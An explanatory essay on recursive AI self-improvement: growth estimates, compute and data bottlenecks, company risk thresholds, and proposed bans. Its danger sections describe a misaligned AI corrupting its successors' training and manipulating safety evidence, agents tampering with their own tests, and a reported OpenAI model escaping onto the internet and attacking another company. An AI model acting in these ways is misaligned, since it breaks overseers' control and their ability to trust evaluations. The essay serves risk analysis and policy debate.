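The second part is mostly guesswork. Davidson said in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that it came from asking various people how large the gains might be and having others review the answers. He agreed that a much wider range, including more dramatic explosions, would be fair.

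Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with present kinds of technology, and a million-fold if they approached *Landauer's limit*, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold if machines in space captured all the Sun's output.

A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. In the example with returns of 1.2, all 40 together take 14 times as long as the first, so the total time depends heavily on the starting speed. The series would take 14 months if the first doubling took one month, and three and a half years if it took three.

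In the 14-month case, the last ten doublings would take two to four days each. That pace isn't possible if each doubling requires a new three-month training run. Developers would have to shorten training drastically, get many doublings from each run, or find most of the improvements by adjusting existing models. The time needed to train each new model could slow the software loop well before it reached any physical limit.

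Forethought considers several outcomes plausible. Software might improve a million-fold or more within months, and the resulting AI might then speed up chipmaking. Software might instead stall after about a thousandfold improvement, leaving chips and factories to drive a slower explosion later. It is also possible that software and chip technology won't accelerate without automated factories. Progress would then start at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speed up over a longer period.

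### Whether chips, data or experiments would hold software back

An early version of this dispute followed Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described how fast a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

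In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) replied that recalcitrance might rise too. Suppose a system has intelligence I, its effort is 2I + 1 and its recalcitrance is I + 1. Its intelligence then grows by 1.5 points a year when I is 1, by 1.9 when I is 10, and by almost exactly 2 when I is 1,000, so growth becomes linear rather than explosive.

Benthall then looked at prediction, which is part of most intelligent behaviour, and listed four ways to get better at it:

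- *More accurate calculation.* This can't go beyond perfect accuracy.
- *Faster calculation.* The hardware sets a limit.
- *Better starting assumptions.* A system can't improve these intelligently without evidence.
- *Better data.* There is no fixed limit, but the data have to come from outside.

Benthall concluded that rewriting its own code could not take a system very far, and that it would mainly need better hardware and data.

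The argument shows that ceilings exist, but not how close they are. Perfectly accurate prediction takes far too much computation for most real problems, so practical systems use approximations that leave a lot of room for improvement. If the possible improvement is anywhere near Forethought's trillionfold estimate, software progress could accelerate for a long time before nearing the ceiling. Benthall's emphasis on hardware and data has held up better, because recent work also treats them as the most likely bottlenecks.

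AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training the models that companies release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs. If AI provided a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they would have to share the existing computing power for experiments. How much they sped up research would then depend on how well more careful thought could replace experiments.

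Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, the two were good substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could make up for a fixed number of chips. The second accounted for frontier experiments becoming more expensive as AI models grow, and in it extra labour helped very little without extra chips. They had limited data, especially on computing power and wages, and don't claim to have settled the matter.

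Intermediate cases are also possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives intellectual work a share of 0.7 in its equation for general technological progress, because labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. In the earlier example, a share of 0.7 would lower the exponent on AI labour from 0.6 to 0.42. This is less than β (0.5), so each doubling would take about 6% more time than the last instead of 7% less. If AI research depends on chips more than most research does, the slowdown would be greater. But AI might be able to do some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending.

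Better algorithms may also need more chips to be much use. Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling T as well raises capability to 40,000.

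They also offer a possible reply. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more computing power every year. If that supply were fixed, they might look for and find different algorithms.

Data could be a bottleneck too. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Other work suggests that new algorithms mainly get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. AI can produce some training data, most easily in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress might accelerate on narrow, checkable tasks, including parts of AI research, before it accelerates more broadly.

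Such an acceleration might be brief if AI improved only some parts of the process. For instance, even an infinitely fast version of the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved would have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

Eth and Davidson conclude that there may be ways around both long training runs and experiments that need a lot of compute. One way to reduce that compute is to test ideas on small models and try only the most promising on large ones, which works if the results carry over. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, the method that the Claude agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. One case proves little, but if such failures are common, AI researchers will need many large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's second model will be closer to the truth.

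Companies can also use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips, which relieves the shortage but ties software progress to manufacturing. Progress could still be fast, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. But if software could improve only as fast as the supply of chips grew, it could not keep accelerating unless chipmaking accelerated too.

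## Dangers and warning signs of each route

A self-improvement loop could do great harm long before it reached any physical limit. The three routes differ in what could go wrong and how much of it outsiders could foresee.

### AI research that outruns its safeguards

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be extremely dangerous, and they apply most directly to the intelligence-first route. One is that RSI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could outpace safety research, company decisions and society's response. If a government takes two years to pass a law and AI progress becomes ten times as fast, AI will advance as much in that time as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

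AI can speed up safety research too, as Claude agents did on the problem of supervising a stronger model. But most models are still poor at choosing between safety proposals, so the parts of the research that need judgement may lag. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a growing gap between AI's capabilities and people's means of control doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may still have some margin. That margin is hard to judge because there is no agreed measure of either the capabilities or the means of control.

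Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. An AI that writes the training code, prepares the data and tests the next model has many chances to pass on its own goals, and Salib's argument suggests why it might. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes a similar threat. AI systems that a company relies on heavily could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe.

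Ord's other two reasons concern larger jumps between models. These would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful models. They would also put a leading company further ahead of a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The table shows both effects, assuming that effective compute now grows tenfold a year and that the rival reaches each level three months after the leader.

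| Pace of progress | Jump between models released six months apart | Lead over a rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Twice as fast | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 100,000-fold | About 320-fold |

A company could keep the jumps small by releasing models more often. But at ten times today's pace, it would have to release one every 18 days, which would leave little time to learn from each.

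### Why the early signs are inside a few companies

The clearest signs of a software loop would be how much research AI does without help, how fast internal test scores rise, and how often agents tamper with their own tests. Only the company's staff can see these directly. From outside, a data centre used to discover better training methods looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, and if the loop needs no extra chips, there is no new construction to notice.

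Outsiders mostly see finished models, which may be well behind the ones a company uses internally. Even METR, after working inside Anthropic, could publish only part of its evidence.

Anthropic's policy provides some warning. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That delay is short at today's pace of progress, but if progress were ten times faster, those 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months do now.

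Even Anthropic's own staff could miss the warning signs. The company expects that AI might by then do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that analysts would have to consider whether AI had manipulated the evidence.

Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen first in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Of the three routes, this one would have the fewest outside witnesses. It could also concentrate power the most, leaving it with one country or even one company if the explosion were large enough.

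### Replicators as an invasive species

In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin compare self-copying machines that evolve to invasive species, and expect that the machines could do far more damage. Other organisms may be able to eat or infect an invasive plant or animal because they share its basic biochemistry, but a machine would have no common ancestry with them.

Taylor and Dorin think that even simple physical replicators might threaten humanity's existence, before they had evolved any complex or intelligent behaviour. If they multiplied and evolved much faster than living things, they could form their own ecosystem and use up the matter, energy and space that existing life needs. The self-replication-first route could therefore end in catastrophe without producing a machine that can design other machines. If it did produce one, natural selection would have shaped that machine's goals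 around survival and reproduction rather than anything people wanted.

How far such machines could spread depends on closure. People could stop the hypothetical robot described earlier by cutting off its supply of chips. A machine that made its own motors and chips, or collected its own materials outdoors, would be an important warning sign. For large machines, these steps would probably require big engineering projects that are hard to hide.

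Once a replicator no longer needed supplies, there might be little time to react. If a population doubled every day and filled a region on the thirtieth day, it would have occupied less than 1% of the region a week earlier.

Taylor and Dorin consider large evolving machines the least likely kind of replicator to appear soon. They expect most near-term progress on physical replicators to happen at the molecular scale, where energy and raw materials are easier to supply. Molecular replicators would also be much harder to spot than a factory. They think the most pressing danger comes from malicious or out-of-control software. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that apparently damaged Iran's nuclear-enrichment facilities, as a sign that software can do physical harm.

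AI companies have treated self-copying software as a warning sign in the past. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024, the company made these abilities a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered justified those safeguards. The current policy has no separate threshold for self-replication.

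### Guidelines for self-replicators

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, has published voluntary guidelines for molecular manufacturing. They rule out artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and discourage any evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems. The Asilomar AI Principles, a voluntary set of rules that leading AI researchers drew up in 2017, call for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively.

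The rule against evolution is fairly easy to follow in software, where copies are normally identical. But copying can be dangerous even without evolution, as ordinary computer viruses show. Taylor and Dorin suggest using self-copying programs to test safeguards against evolution before anyone has to rely on those safeguards in physical machines.

### Chip factories that outsiders can watch

Better chips would let companies build more capable models, so the chip route could lead to the same dangers as the intelligence-first route. A danger specific to the chip route is that the AI designing a chip could hide a fault in it. The fault would end up in every copy, and engineers can't correct a finished chip as easily as a program.

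The chip route gives outsiders more warning because it depends on large physical projects. A new factory takes years to build, needs a lot of electricity, and uses equipment from a few suppliers. A government that tracked construction and equipment orders could see a big increase in computing power coming long before anyone used it.

These signs show how many chips are coming but not whether AI designed them, because a chip designed by AI looks like any other. A self-improvement loop that used reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) could run entirely inside one office.

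Forethought expects power to be less concentrated if progress depends on chip technology. The owners of AI chips and algorithms would still have direct control, but the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment would have considerable indirect power. The Netherlands, for example, could slow the loop by restricting exports of ASML's machines.

If robots also built the factories, Forethought expects power to spread further, to the owners of mines, construction companies and power plants. China and the Gulf states could then play a large part because they can expand their industry quickly, and authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democratic ones. Spreading power more widely makes a takeover by one company less likely, but more governments would then have to agree on any limit.

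### Company thresholds for automated AI research

Three leading AI companies have set thresholds for AI that automates AI research: Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the wording of Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI first published its framework in 2023, and in May 2026 described it as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

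Each company has one test for how fast AI progresses and another for whether AI can replace researchers:

| Company | Test of speed | Test of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Double the rate of progress", with AI plausibly a major cause | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | The model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost |
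| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |

OpenAI's tests in the table define its "Critical" level. A model reaches the lower "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.

The speed thresholds differ a lot. A company that improved its models three times as fast as before would easily exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google gives no figure, so its staff must decide what "substantially" means.

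Anthropic measures progress in multiples. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity isn't enough unless the models also improve twice as fast.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, the threshold is not crossed, even though AI has doubled the rate from what it would have been. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic RSI, so it also asks whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

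### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

In response to this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, more thorough tests of its models' goals, and public risk reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. If it redacts a report so heavily that readers can't judge the risk for themselves, it must show outside reviewers everything the law allows. The plans don't include an automatic pause.

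Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, but its own are worse. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

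GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a real problem, but the new policy lets the company continue in the situation it considers likely, a close race against less careful rivals.

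Under its framework, OpenAI must not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have reduced the risks enough. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would be good enough.

Google requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before releasing a model widely, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this approach to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research. That matters because a model on this route could do most of its damage before any customer had used it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may soon reach it.

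### Verdicts on current models

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the company saw no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, but was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave the *Financial Times* a different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. The two accounts may be compatible, because Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to mean AI that helps researchers with tasks such as tuning settings and generating data. Four releases in five weeks also don't show that the underlying technology advanced four times. But a test that depends on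 "substantially accelerating" progress is vague enough to allow both accounts.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is still disputed, and METR's central estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold to settle the dispute. The answer also depends on a forecast of whether the trend will lead to further acceleration.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". According to a critique of OpenAI's red line, the company's safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The critic wants independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Google's framework has a similar weakness, since it still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

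Cybersecurity shows how such a dispute might go. In July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. OpenAI has also announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The victim of a cyberattack can report it, but a model could cross the threshold for self-improvement without anyone outside the company noticing.

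### Proposed bans in the United States

Some politicians want legal limits instead of company promises. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the Reason magazine article that describes these plans, objects that the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use.

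A ban on RSI has the same difficulty. Companies define the term differently, and some include any feedback from AI on how to improve a model. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune in *What is recursive self-improvement?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A law based on the broad definition would prohibit this. If the law covered only fully autonomous systems, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step, even if that employee understood little of the work.

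Ord lists other possible restrictions, including careful monitoring, meaningful human control, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and a limit on how much capability may increase each month. A monthly limit avoids having to define self-improvement. But regulators would need to measure progress inside the company, and a company could hold back its models' scores to stay under the limit.

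### Whether talk of self-improvement serves the companies

Sceptics suspect that AI companies exaggerate RSI because investors find it exciting. Salvaggio points out that METR published its report on Anthropic less than two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing, in which Anthropic sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. He describes the "intelligence explosion" as one of the promises of the AI boom.

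He also attributes the rising scores to how models are now trained. Developers reward them for answers that a computer can check, which greatly improves their programming and mathematics. Tests of AI research tend to use checkable answers too, so they measure what this training improves. Higher scores therefore don't mean that models are getting better at the other things they would need to improve themselves, such as choosing a research question. Thickstun, who is similarly cautious, says that attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones have so far brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps.

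The commercial motive is a good reason to check the companies' figures carefully, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong. Anthropic also has a reason to play down its progress, since crossing its own threshold would bring extra obligations. Salvaggio calls METR's report "commissioned by Anthropic", but METR took no money for it. METR's estimate was also far lower than the productivity gain Anthropic's own researchers had reported.

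Salvaggio accepts that the gains on checkable tasks are real, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to large leaps than they were during the earlier attempts Thickstun describes. He has no financial reason to promote RSI and wants it stopped, calling it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

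Some of the boldest predictions can soon be checked. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. If he is right, models should soon be able to answer research questions and also choose good ones, which is the ability Salvaggio finds missing.
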